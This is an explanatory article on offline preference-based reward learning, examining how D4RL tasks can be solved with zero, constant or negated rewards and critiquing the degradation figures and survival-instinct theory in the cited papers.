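# Offline preference-learning benchmarks that can be solved without an informative reward

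## How rewards are learned from recorded data, and how the result is tested

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of recordings, with no further contact with the environment. D4RL, a public collection of such recordings released in 2020, is now commonly used to test methods that learn a reward function from people's preferences. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) reported that on many D4RL tasks the agent does about as well when every reward in the recordings is set to zero or the same constant as when it has the true rewards. A good policy on such a task is therefore not evidence that the method learned the reward well.

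### Learning a policy from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a rule P(s′ | s, a) for the probability of each next state, a distribution of starting states, a reward function r(s, a) that attaches a number to each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on what came before. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the return of that trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

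r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps from now is multiplied by about 0.37. The aim is to find a policy that maximizes expected return.

An agent ordinarily learns by trial and error. It acts, observes the reward and the next state, adjusts its policy and acts again. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the offline setting as one in which another policy, which may be unknown, is used to collect the data once, and the agent acts only after training has ended. This is attractive in robotics, healthcare or driving, where trial and error is expensive or dangerous.

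Most standard algorithms fail without fresh data. They estimate a value Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s, and update it towards r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action with the highest current estimate in the next state, s′. If the data don't include a′ in s′, its estimate is a guess. Choosing the highest estimate favors guesses that are too high, and each update carries the error back to earlier states. An online agent would soon try the overrated action and correct the estimate, but an offline agent cannot.

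Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem "extrapolation error" and showed how severe it can be. They trained two agents with the same algorithm on the same data, but only one agent collected the data by acting in the environment. The other did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, they gave an agent a million transitions from a trained expert, and it still drifted towards non-expert actions and failed to learn.

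The usual remedy is to keep the policy close to the recorded actions, where the estimates have some data behind them. All four algorithms that Shin and colleagues tested do this, in different ways:

- Advantage-Weighted Regression (AWR), which Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, introduced, trains the policy to copy recorded actions and gives more weight to an action the further its return exceeded the estimated average for that state.
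- Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), the proposal of Fujimoto and colleagues, has a generative model suggest actions that resemble the recorded ones, and a value network picks the best of them.
- Bootstrapping Error Accumulation Reduction (BEAR), from Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, is looser: the policy may choose any action that was reasonably likely in the data, in whatever proportions it likes.
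- Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, pushes value estimates down for the actions the policy favors and up for the recorded ones, so that the policy's estimated value is a lower bound on its true value.

Researchers call this design principle pessimism, and it is a large part of why the rewards can matter so little. Behavioral cloning takes the principle to its extreme, copying the recorded actions by supervised learning and using no reward. The four algorithms fall between cloning and unconstrained optimization. The policies they learn depend on both the rewards and the recorded behavior, and the final score does not separate the two.

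### From preferences to a reward function

So far, every recorded transition has come with a reward. For many tasks, nobody can write down a good reward function, and one alternative is to ask people. In a preference query, a person sees two short trajectory segments and says which is better. This is usually much easier than scoring every moment or demonstrating the task.

To turn the answers into a reward function, Shin and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. A neural network assigns a predicted reward to every state. Write R(A) for the sum of these predictions over segment A, and R(B) for the sum over segment B. The model then gives the probability that the person prefers A as

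exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

Suppose R(A) = 4 and R(B) = 3. The probability that the person picks A is then 54.6 / (54.6 + 20.1), or about 73%. Totals of 104 and 103 would give the same probability, because only the difference counts. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the answers people gave more probable. If the person picks B, which had a predicted probability of only 27%, training raises R(B) relative to R(A).

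A network that assigns the same number to every state predicts a 50% chance that the person prefers either of two segments of equal length. A constant reward therefore represents a reward model that has learned nothing about the person's preferences.

Shin and colleagues call their whole procedure Offline Preference-based Reward Learning, or OPRL. Nothing in it requires a new step in the environment, since the segments for the queries come from the same dataset that later trains the policy:

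1. Cut the recorded trajectories into short segments and form random pairs.
2. Estimate how informative an answer would be for each pair, and choose the pair with the highest estimate.
3. Ask which of the two segments is better, and store the answer.
4. Retrain the reward model on all answers so far, and go back to step 2 until the queries run out.
5. Label every transition in the dataset with the learned reward.
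6. Run an offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the relabeled data.

Most of the design choices lie in the second step. The variant that did best overall trains several reward networks from different random starting points and selects pairs on which they disagree. If a fraction p of the networks rates the first segment higher, the disagreement is p(1 − p). With seven networks, a four-to-three split gives 0.245, close to the maximum of 0.25, and full agreement gives 0. The procedure uses few queries. In the simplest maze it starts from 5 random pairs and adds one per round, while for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it starts from 50 and adds ten per round.

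In the D4RL comparisons, a program answered the queries instead of a person. It chose whichever segment had the higher return under the true reward, meaning the one the benchmark's designers defined. This makes query methods easier to compare, but it also makes the labels more consistent than a person's would be.

### What D4RL contains

Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) built *D4RL* to measure progress in offline reinforcement learning. Each task pairs a dataset, typically of about a million steps, with a simulator for running and scoring the finished policy. Earlier tests mostly used recordings of partly trained agents. They wanted data closer to what practical applications would supply, such as human demonstrations, logs of behavior aimed at some other goal, and mixtures of good and bad policies.

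Five of the environments matter here. HalfCheetah and Hopper are bodies simulated in the MuJoCo physics engine. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner that should move forward as fast as possible, and Hopper is a single hopping leg. In Maze2D, the agent pushes a ball through a maze to a fixed goal. A planner generated the data by steering the ball to a series of randomly chosen goals, so the recordings cover the maze but don't specifically target the agent's fixed goal. Flow is a traffic simulation in which the agent controls some of the vehicles on a ring road or at a highway merge and should keep traffic moving. In Franka Kitchen, a robot arm faces a microwave, a kettle, a light, cabinets and an oven, and must bring several of them into a required state.

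For HalfCheetah and Hopper the name of a dataset tells who produced it:

- "random" data come from a policy with random initial parameters;
- "medium" data come from a policy whose training the designers stopped early;
- "medium-replay" data are everything that the agent experienced during training until it reached the medium level;
- "medium-expert" data mix expert and weaker behavior in equal parts;
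- "expert" data, which D4RL took over from earlier work, record a well-trained policy.

Flow also has "random" data, from vehicles with random accelerations. The three kitchen datasets instead consist of human demonstrations. In "complete", the demonstrator performs all the required subtasks in order. In "partial", only some of the recordings solve the task, and in "mixed", none solves it from beginning to end.

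To compare tasks, Fu and colleagues rescale the returns so that 0 is the score of a policy that picks actions uniformly at random and 100 is the score of a domain-specific expert. Their baseline results already hinted that a method could do well on some datasets without using rewards. On the medium-expert data for Hopper, behavioral cloning, which ignores rewards, scored 111.9, ahead of BCQ at 110.9 and CQL at 98.7. On the random data for HalfCheetah, however, cloning scored 2.1 and CQL scored 35.4.

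This is useful to know but not much of a problem when the benchmark is used to compare offline algorithms, because cloning is one of the baselines and anyone can see when an algorithm fails to beat it. It became a problem when researchers started using D4RL to test preference learning. They hide the dataset's rewards, learn a substitute reward from preference queries, train a policy on the substitute, and score that policy by the true reward.

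### Why a good score needs a control

In offline learning, the reward is not the only thing that affects the policy, so a good policy does not prove that the learned reward is good. As a control, researchers can run the same algorithm on the same data with an uninformative reward, such as zero everywhere, and measure how much worse the policy gets.

In a hypothetical example, a policy trained on the true reward scores 100 and one trained on a learned reward scores 95. Whether the learned reward succeeded depends on what the same algorithm scores with every reward set to zero. If it scores 20, the learned reward has recovered 75 of the 80 points that the true reward adds. If it scores 94, the learned reward has added only one point, which ordinary variation between training runs could explain. A benchmark like the second is also useless for ranking methods, since good and bad reward models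 will all score between 94 and 100.

Researchers had already found a version of this problem in imitation learning, where an agent learns from demonstrations. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) examined a popular method that trains a network, the discriminator, to tell the expert's behavior from the agent's, and rewards the agent for behavior that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. They froze an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for everything, so every step earned the same positive reward. With no demonstrations and no reward learning, the agent reached a return of around 1,000 on Hopper, about a third of the expert's. A Hopper episode ends when the body falls, so any constant positive reward encourages the agent to stay upright, which is much of the task.

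*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) turned that observation into a pair of diagnostic tasks. The environment has three states. The agent can move between two of them until the ten steps are up, or move to the third and end the episode early. Every reward is +1 in the first task, so the best policy is to stay, and −1 in the second, so the best policy is to leave. Two implementations of the discriminator method matched the expert on the first task and did worse than random on the second, while a third did the reverse. An implementation of preference learning compared segments of equal length, so every comparison was a tie and the reward network kept its random initial values, yet some runs still reached expert performance.

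Shin and colleagues cite *DERAIL* for the claim that a learned reward of +1 or −1 everywhere is often enough to imitate a policy on standard benchmarks. *DERAIL* makes a narrower point, warning about tasks whose episodes vary in length. According to the documentation of imitation, a software library for this kind of research, the learner needs to find only the sign of the reward in two common practice tasks, MountainCar and CartPole. By default, the library blocks several reward-learning algorithms from training on tasks with variable episode length, and its maintainers recommend fixed-length episodes instead.

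Following that advice removes one way to solve a task without an informative reward, but offline data create another. Shin, Brown and Dragan first reported this in 2021 in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning that already tested the method, then called OPAL, with zero and constant rewards. The longer version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023, renamed the method OPRL. One of its tasks is HalfCheetah, where every episode has the same length, so a constant reward cannot encourage the agent to survive longer. Even so, on most of the HalfCheetah datasets, the policy performed almost as well without the true rewards.

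## What happened when the rewards were replaced

Shin and colleagues trained AWR, BCQ, BEAR and CQL on 17 D4RL datasets (five from HalfCheetah, five from Hopper, three from Franka Kitchen, and two each from Maze2D and Flow). They trained each algorithm on each dataset under three conditions: with the true rewards, with every reward set to zero, and with every reward set to the dataset's average. The recorded states and actions stayed the same. They then ran the trained policies in the simulator and scored them by the true reward. Each published score is the mean of three training runs with different random seeds, for a total of 612 runs.

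### AWR with and without the true rewards

The paper's main results are for AWR. The table shows seven of the 17 datasets. The scores are raw returns in each environment's own units, so scores on Hopper and HalfCheetah can't be compared. The last column is the paper's measure of how much the true reward improves performance.

| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy | Degradation |
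|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 1152.1 | 1192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0.0% |
| hopper-random | 123.3 | 129.8 | 29.1 | 18.3 | 0.0% |
| halfcheetah-medium | 4096.0 | 3984.4 | 3898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
| halfcheetah-random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 20.0% |
| maze2d-medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |
| maze2d-umaze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 87.3% |
| flow-merge-random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 57.7% |

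On hopper-medium, AWR did slightly better with the average reward than with the true one. On halfcheetah-medium, it lost 112 points out of 4,096. These results are typical, since the reported degradation is under 5% on ten of the 17 datasets.

The mazes are different because only the true reward, which rises as the ball gets closer to the fixed goal, distinguishes that goal from any other place. Without it, the trained policy does little better than random movement in the smaller maze and worse in the larger one. Shin and colleagues conclude that a learned reward matters most when the data are random or come from many different tasks.

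Replacing the rewards with their average or with zero can give very different results on Hopper. On hopper-random, an agent trained with the average reward does as well as one trained with the true reward, but an agent trained with zero reward stays close to a random policy. Episodes end when the agent falls, so a positive constant favors longer recordings, while zero gives them no advantage. An experimenter who tried only zero would have concluded that this dataset needs an informative reward.

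### How the paper measures the loss

Let T be the score with the true reward. Let B be the best, and W the worst, of three other scores: the average-reward policy, the zero-reward policy and the random policy. The degradation percentage is then

max(T − B, 0) / (T − W) × 100%.

For maze2d-umaze, T = 104.4, B = 56.5 and W = 49.5. The loss (T − B) is 47.9 points out of a range (T − W) of 54.9, or about 87%. For halfcheetah-medium, T = 4096.0, B = 3984.4 and W = −285.8, so the loss is 111.6 points out of 4381.8, or 2.5%. In this case W is the random policy's score, so AWR makes 97.5% of its improvement over random behavior without any information about the task.

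The formula compares the true-reward policy with the best of the three alternatives, so it tends to understate how much the reward matters to training. On flow-merge-random, both policies trained on constant rewards score about 85, and the random policy scores 117. The formula therefore uses the random policy and gives 57.7%. Using the better of the two trained policies instead would give 99.5%.

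Shin and colleagues set a threshold of 20% to leave OPRL enough room to improve on the uninformative rewards. Five tasks qualified: maze2d-umaze, maze2d-medium, flow-merge-random, halfcheetah-random and kitchen-complete. They used these for their main tests of preference learning.

### The "Random" column

The fourth column of scores, labelled "Random", is for a policy that acts at random, not one trained on random rewards. The entry is −285.8 for all five HalfCheetah datasets and 18.3 for all five Hopper datasets, and it is the same in the tables for all four algorithms. Scores from training on random rewards would vary with the dataset and the algorithm, but a policy that acts at random uses neither, so it needs only one score per environment. The paper's appendix also compares the zero and average rewards with "a purely random policy", and the description of the experiment mentions no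 other replacement rewards.

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) ran the random-reward experiment in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, where they also trained on the true reward with its sign reversed. Later work often treats their results and those of Shin and colleagues as one finding. For example, *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites both papers for the observation that D4RL scores can be high even with "wrong rewards". Li and colleagues use that phrase for zero, random and negated rewards, but of those three, Shin and colleagues trained only on zero rewards.

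### Two doubtful choices among the five

Halfcheetah-random is right at the 20% threshold. The paper reports 20.0%, and its scores give 59.3 / 296.8, or 19.98%. Those scores are rounded, so the exact value could be above or below 20%.

In the 2021 workshop paper, halfcheetah-random looked like the clearest case of all. There, Shin and colleagues divided the loss by the absolute value of the true-reward score alone, and used a threshold of 25%. The scores were the same, but the formula gave 59.3 / 11.0, or 539.1%. That formula is flawed because its result depends on where a task's scale has its zero. If every return on halfcheetah-random were 1,000 points higher, the policies would be exactly as good relative to each other, but the percentage would drop from 539% to about 6%. The 2023 formula compares differences with differences, so such a shift doesn't affect it. It also moved halfcheetah-random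 from first place to last among the selected tasks. With the 2023 formula and the old threshold of 25%, the task would not have qualified.

A more basic reason to doubt it as a test for AWR is that AWR scores only 11.0 there even with the true reward, whereas CQL scores 3140.7 on the same data. AWR's true-reward and zero-reward policies differ by 59 points, but both perform poorly.

The degradation figure for kitchen-complete is hard to check because the paper gives kitchen scores to only one decimal place. AWR scores 0.3 with both the true reward and the zero reward, which implies no degradation, yet the paper reports 25.0%. Rounding could explain this, since unrounded scores of 0.333 with the true reward and 0.25 with the zero reward would give exactly 25%. Rounding cannot explain the figure for kitchen-mixed, where the printed scores are 0.3 with the true reward and 0.5 with the average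 reward. The uninformative reward did better, so the degradation should be 0%, but the paper reports 16.7%. That is under the threshold, so the error did not affect the selection, but it is a reason not to rely on the kitchen figures.

The case is much stronger for the other three tasks. The two mazes and flow-merge-random are far above the threshold, and they exceed it under either formula.

### The other three algorithms

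The appendix has corresponding tables for BCQ, BEAR and CQL, but they still use the 2021 formula, so their percentages are not comparable with those for AWR. For example, the appendix gives a degradation of 274.1% for CQL on flow-ring-random, while the 2023 formula gives 20.4% for the same scores.

The next table shows how many tasks are above 20%, first using the printed percentages and then applying the 2023 formula to all the scores. For AWR, both counts include the two doubtful tasks.

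| Algorithm | As printed | 2023 formula | Tasks above 20% with the 2023 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWR | 5 | 5 | both mazes, flow-merge, halfcheetah-random, kitchen-complete |
| BCQ | 6 | 5 | both mazes, flow-merge, flow-ring, hopper-medium-expert |
| BEAR | 1 | 1 | maze2d-umaze |
| CQL | 8 | 8 | both mazes, flow-merge, flow-ring, halfcheetah-random, halfcheetah-medium-replay, hopper-random, hopper-medium-replay |

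BEAR has one task in each count, but a different task each time. In the printed percentages it is halfcheetah-random, at 160.5%. That figure is so large because the old formula divides by BEAR's true-reward score, which is 0.8 on this task. With the 2023 formula it is maze2d-umaze, which rises from 10.3% to 32%, while halfcheetah-random falls to about 0.5%.

Of the 68 combinations of algorithm and task, 19 are above the threshold and 49 are below it. This supports the paper's main claim that many of these tasks are poor tests of a learned reward. However, the reward isn't necessarily redundant in all 49, because the formula also gives a low percentage when an algorithm fails to learn from the true reward. For example, BEAR has 0% degradation on two of the five selected tasks only because it does worse than the random policy even with the true reward. It scores 18.6 on maze2d-medium, where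 the random policy scores 44.8, and 75.9 on flow-merge-random, where the random policy scores 117.0.

CQL depends on the reward more than the others do, and the difference is largest on the mixed recordings of halfcheetah-medium-replay:

- AWR scores 4138.2 with the true reward, 3934.7 with the average reward and 3830.2 with zero.
- CQL scores 5602.9 with the true reward, 1145.4 with the average reward and −512.2 with zero, which is worse than the random policy.

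With the true reward, CQL performs considerably better than AWR on these data, but it loses nearly all of that performance without it. Someone who tested only AWR would reject the dataset as a benchmark for reward learning, while someone who tested only CQL would probably recommend it. A dataset's suitability therefore depends on the algorithm. Of the 17 datasets, only maze2d-umaze exceeds the threshold with all four algorithms. Kitchen-complete exceeds it only with AWR, and halfcheetah-random, which is marginal for AWR, has a degradation of 96% with CQL.

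The comparisons are also quite noisy. Three seeds are few for reinforcement learning, and the tables don't show how much results varied between them. Some gaps are large and in the wrong direction. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, for example, CQL scores 3544.6 with the true reward and 5505.3 with zero reward. Removing the reward is unlikely to help this much, and gaps of a similar size elsewhere in the tables are equally suspect.

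### Do expert data make the reward unnecessary?

Shin and colleagues make the stronger claim that datasets containing only expert behavior do not require learning a reward function, because an uninformative reward often leads to expert performance. Their explanation is that many offline algorithms resemble behavioral cloning, so they can perform well by copying the expert, whatever the rewards are.

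The explanation is plausible, but most of the paper's scores are a weak test of it. On D4RL's scale, an expert scores about 12,135 on HalfCheetah and 3,234 on Hopper. The policies trained on expert data scored as follows.

| Dataset and algorithm | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-expert, AWR | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 |
| halfcheetah-expert, BCQ | 63.6 | 115.8 | −32.4 |
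| halfcheetah-expert, BEAR | 11329.1 | 11268.9 | 10627.6 |
| halfcheetah-expert, CQL | 258.2 | 45.5 | 3546.6 |
| hopper-expert, AWR | 571.7 | 617.2 | 427.6 |
| hopper-expert, BCQ | 241.5 | 268.1 | 343.3 |
| hopper-expert, BEAR | 2110.6 | 2925.9 | 2826.3 |
| hopper-expert, CQL | 919.1 | 904.1 | 2092.7 |

BEAR's results on halfcheetah-expert match the claim. BEAR scores close to the expert with the true reward and only 60 points lower with the average reward. On hopper-expert, it scores higher with either constant reward than with the true one.

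AWR's results are much harder to interpret. Its scores on halfcheetah-expert barely change without the true reward, but they are around 4% of the expert's. AWR may ignore the reward because the data are already good, or AWR, as trained here, may have learned too little from these data for any reward to make much difference. BCQ's and CQL's results on halfcheetah-expert are hard to interpret for the same reason.

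Other AWR scores support the second reading. AWR reaches 4096.0 on halfcheetah-medium, where the data come from a partly trained policy, but only 669.9 on halfcheetah-medium-expert, where half of the data come from an expert. Hopper-medium-expert allows a more direct check, because AWR with zero reward is equivalent to behavioral cloning. Zero-reward AWR scores 587.3 there, while the cloning baseline published with D4RL scores 3621.2. The two results may come from different versions of the dataset, but the gap is very large for what should be the same method, which suggests a problem with how this AWR was trained rather than with the data.

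Experiments with stronger learners mostly support the claim. Li and colleagues trained five offline algorithms on the expert datasets with their three wrong rewards. All five reached expert-level performance on HalfCheetah and on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker. On hopper-expert, three did well, but CQL and Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), a newer algorithm, scored lower than they did with the true reward. Expert data therefore make the reward unnecessary in many cases.

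The weak-learner objection also doesn't apply to some of the original results. BCQ on halfcheetah-medium-expert scores 10905.8 with the true reward, 11146.9 with the average reward and 11030.3 with zero reward. The algorithm has plainly learned to run well, although only half of the data come from an expert, and changing the reward makes no visible difference. BEAR gives a similar result on halfcheetah-medium, with lower scores of 5260.9, 4910.3 and 4941.4. These results are better evidence for the paper's main finding than many of the AWR rows.

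More recent work has repeated the comparison with other algorithms. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) trained IQL with the true reward and with a reward of zero on 12 D4RL tasks, as reference points for their learned rewards. On most of the tasks, policies trained on learned rewards scored between these two reference points. Their reward-learning methods differed widely in how well they predicted preferences, but the resulting policies performed about equally well. They note that other work, including work on language models, has also found this weak link between reward accuracy and policy performance, so redundant rewards need not be the whole explanation.

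## Why a policy can be good without an informative reward

Even when the rewards contain no information, an offline algorithm can learn from the actions in the recordings and the lengths of the episodes. Shin and colleagues worked this out for AWR in an appendix. Li and colleagues then developed a more general theory, which also covers misleading rewards.

### What AWR does with a constant reward

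AWR looks for the policy π that maximizes the average, over all recorded states and actions, of

log π(a | s) × exp((R − V(s)) / β).

The exponential is the weight each recorded action gets. R is the return that followed the action, V(s) is the average return from that state, and β is a positive number that controls how much more weight better actions get.

If every reward is zero, then R and V(s) are zero too, and every weight is exp(0) = 1. Shin and colleagues show that the objective then reduces to the average of log π(a | s), which behavioral cloning maximizes. The policy should therefore be about as good as the recorded behavior.

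IQL uses the same kind of weights to obtain its policy, so it should behave similarly. Scores from Li and colleagues mostly support this. On D4RL's 0-to-100 scale, IQL with zero rewards scored 53.1 on hopper-medium and cloning scored 53.3. On halfcheetah-medium-replay, IQL scored 36.1 and cloning 35.9.

A nonzero constant reward can have a different effect. Suppose two recorded runs pass through the same state and take different actions there, after which one lasts 100 more steps and the other lasts 50. With a reward of 1 at every step and γ = 0.99, their returns are 63.40 and 39.50, which are 11.95 above and below the average of 51.45. With β = 10, the actions' weights are exp(1.195) = 3.30 and exp(−1.195) = 0.30, so the action that led to the longer run counts about eleven times as much. A reward of −1 at every step would swap the weights.

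When a fall ends the episode, a constant positive reward gives longer runs a higher return, so it favors the action that was probably better. If all runs from a state have the same length, this advantage disappears and a constant reward has the same effect as a reward of zero.

AWR's scores fit this explanation. On all five Hopper datasets, where the average reward is positive, AWR scored higher with the average reward than with zero reward, by between 28.5 points (hopper-medium-expert) and 229.2 points (hopper-medium). On HalfCheetah, where all episodes are equally long, the average reward did better on three datasets and worse on two. With only three seeds, this is weak evidence. Five wins out of five would happen by chance about 3% of the time, and with BCQ, BEAR and CQL, the average reward beat zero in only 9 of the 15 Hopper comparisons.

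The argument also explains only policies that match the recorded behavior, or improve on it somewhat when a constant positive reward favors long episodes. It does not explain why Li and colleagues found policies that were far better than cloning even though their training rewards penalized success.

### Pessimism as a constraint to stay within the data

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a pessimistic algorithm lowers its value estimate for each action by a penalty that grows with the uncertainty about that action. Suppose the data contain one action 100 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and another action once, with a reward of 1. If the penalty is 1/√n for an action recorded n times, the first action is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and the second is worth 1 − 1 = 0. Replacing every reward with zero changes the values to −0.1 and −1. The algorithm still chooses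 the first action, but now only because that action has the smaller penalty.

Value estimates account for future steps, so the penalties also lower the value of actions that lead to poorly covered states many steps later. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) contrasts these penalties with the optimism common in online learning, which encourages an agent to go beyond the states and actions it already has data on.

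Li and colleagues call the resulting behavior a "survival instinct". They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximizing return on the dataset's rewards while taking only actions that the dataset contains for the current state. If all rewards are zero, every policy that satisfies this constraint has the same return, and the algorithm learns one of them.

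The proof relies on a pessimistic algorithm performing well under many different assumptions about what lies outside the data. One such assumption is that every unrecorded action carries a large penalty. A policy that does well even then must rarely take unrecorded actions. Li and colleagues prove this robustness for several algorithms, but not for any of the four that Shin and colleagues tested.

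They illustrate the theory with a small grid that contains a key and some lava. The reward is 1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for every other action. The dataset has 100 identical episodes that reach the key by the best route and 400 identical episodes that touch the lava and stop there. Cloning copies the more common behavior, walks into the lava and gets a return of −1.19. Pessimistic value iteration, an algorithm of the kind described above, gets the best possible return, 0.92, with the true reward and with all three wrong rewards (zero, random and negated).

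The difference comes from how the episodes end. The recordings contain no action after the lava, so the algorithm gives that state the lowest value allowed. Episodes that reach the key continue for the full 20 steps and avoid this penalty. With zero rewards and no extra penalty for rare actions, the route to the key has a value of 0 and the route into the lava has a value of −1. Li and colleagues chose both the dataset and the lowest value, so the grid demonstrates the mechanism without showing how common it is.

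### When staying within the data is enough

Staying within the data helps only if the policies that do so are good, a property Li and colleagues call positive data bias. Their definition covers every policy that stays almost entirely within the data and is nearly optimal for some wrong reward in a given class. The data are 1/ε-positively biased if each of these policies has a return under the true reward at most ε below the best possible, apart from a term that vanishes as the policies get closer to optimal. A smaller ε means a stronger bias.

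Data from an optimal policy have infinite bias, because following that policy is the only way to stay within the data. Lower-quality data can also have a strong bias if longer episodes are better, which is common when a fall or an intervention cuts bad episodes short. However, good demonstrations don't guarantee a strong bias. If an expert occasionally takes a very bad action, cloning will rarely copy it, but a policy that always takes that action may still stay within the data.

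The main theorem combines the two ideas. Informally, if the data have a positive bias and the algorithm is pessimistic enough, then any reward in the class produces a policy that is close to optimal on the true reward and unlikely to leave the data. The remaining error shrinks with more data and more pessimism, down to the ε set by the bias. The theorem also requires that:

- the rewards are bounded;
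- the data include every state and action that the optimal policy visits;
- leaving the data very slightly can improve the return only very slightly.

The theorem mainly shows that pessimism keeps a policy within the data. It assumes that such policies are also good, and whether a real dataset satisfies this assumption is an empirical question.

### The experiments with wrong rewards

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents, each with either the true reward or one of the three wrong ones. The random rewards were drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. They used 15 D4RL datasets, from Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and 15 tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. For the final results, they trained each combination with ten seeds.

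The experiments covered five algorithms. ATAC and PSPI, which the theory covers, evaluate a policy using a pessimistic value estimate that is consistent with the data. CQL and IQL are widely used. Decision Transformer is a sequence model that predicts actions from a desired return and has no explicit pessimism.

They also deleted the transitions in which the body falls from the Hopper and Walker2d datasets with wrong rewards, because otherwise an agent could fall and still be within the data. To separate the effect of deleting the falls from the effect of changing the reward, they trained four of the algorithms on the true reward with the falls deleted. The table gives some of the scores.

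| Dataset and algorithm | Cloning | True reward | True reward, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium, ATAC | 53.3 | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper-random, ATAC | 3.6 | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| walker2d-medium, ATAC | 68.1 | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| hopper-medium-replay, ATAC | 26.7 | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
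| hopper-medium-replay, IQL | 26.7 | 61.0 | 6.1 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| walker2d-medium, CQL | 68.1 | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| halfcheetah-medium, ATAC | 42.2 | 51.2 | – | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert, ATAC | 67.9 | 91.5 | – | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert, CQL | 67.9 | 75.2 | – | 81.2 | 69.6 | 42.4 |

Imitation cannot explain ATAC's result on hopper-medium. Trained with negated rewards, ATAC scored 91.5, far above behavior cloning and slightly above its own score with the true reward. Hopper's true reward includes a bonus for every step the body stays up, so the negated reward penalizes staying up. The policy still stayed up for an average of 998 of the 1,000 steps, compared with 457 in the recordings.

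On hopper-random, most of the wrong rewards' large apparent lead over the true reward comes from deleting the falls. With the falls deleted, the true reward scores 18.8, about the same as random rewards.

Medium-replay data come from many different policies, so a learned policy can stay within the data in many ways, only some of them good. With the wrong rewards, ATAC lost between a quarter and half of its score on hopper-medium-replay, although it still did much better than behavior cloning.

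CQL nearly always failed with wrong rewards on four of the five Walker2d datasets, all except the expert data. These failures are weak evidence that CQL needs the true reward, because it also failed with the true reward once the falls were removed. On walker2d-medium, its score with the true reward dropped from 81.4 to 2.1. IQL's collapse on hopper-medium-replay is weak evidence for the same reason. Li and colleagues suggest that training becomes less stable without the signals that mark the end of an episode.

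HalfCheetah is a cleaner test because there are no falls to delete. On halfcheetah-medium, ATAC with wrong rewards did about as well as cloning and somewhat worse than with the true reward. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, ATAC with wrong rewards lost about half its score and did worse than cloning. CQL did well on that dataset with zero and random rewards but dropped to 42.4 with negated ones. So an algorithm can do well with an uninformative reward on a dataset where a misleading reward greatly lowers its score.

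In the Meta-World experiments, success ended the episode, while failed attempts ran until a limit of 500 steps. The negated rewards were never below zero, so long failures could collect more reward than quick successes. ATAC nevertheless succeeded 92% of the time at inserting a peg with negated rewards, compared with 82% with the true reward and 58% for behavior cloning. If it had simply favored high recorded returns, it should have learned to fail. A pessimistic algorithm can treat success as a safe state to remain in, whereas the data for a failed attempt stops at the step limit and doesn't show what would happen next. Other results were worse. With zero rewards, ATAC's success rate at inserting an object by hand fell from 80% to 36%, and CQL's at opening a door fell from 82% to 7%.

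These experiments removed the information in the reward but kept some information about the task, because deleting falls and marking successes require knowing what counts as each. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Meta-World data without success markers would generally have no positive bias, since every episode would last 500 steps.

They also used the true reward to choose settings. For every algorithm except Decision Transformer, they tried up to four settings for each dataset and type of reward, and kept the one whose policies scored best in the simulator. Someone without the true reward could not do this, so the wrong-reward scores may be higher than a user would get in practice.

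### Estimating the bias of a dataset

Li and colleagues estimate positive data bias by dividing the best achievable return by the gap between that return and the worst score from the three wrong rewards. If the best return is 100 and the worst wrong-reward score is 80, the estimate is 100 / (100 − 80) = 5. A worst score of 0 gives an estimate of 1, and a worst score at or above 100 gives infinity.

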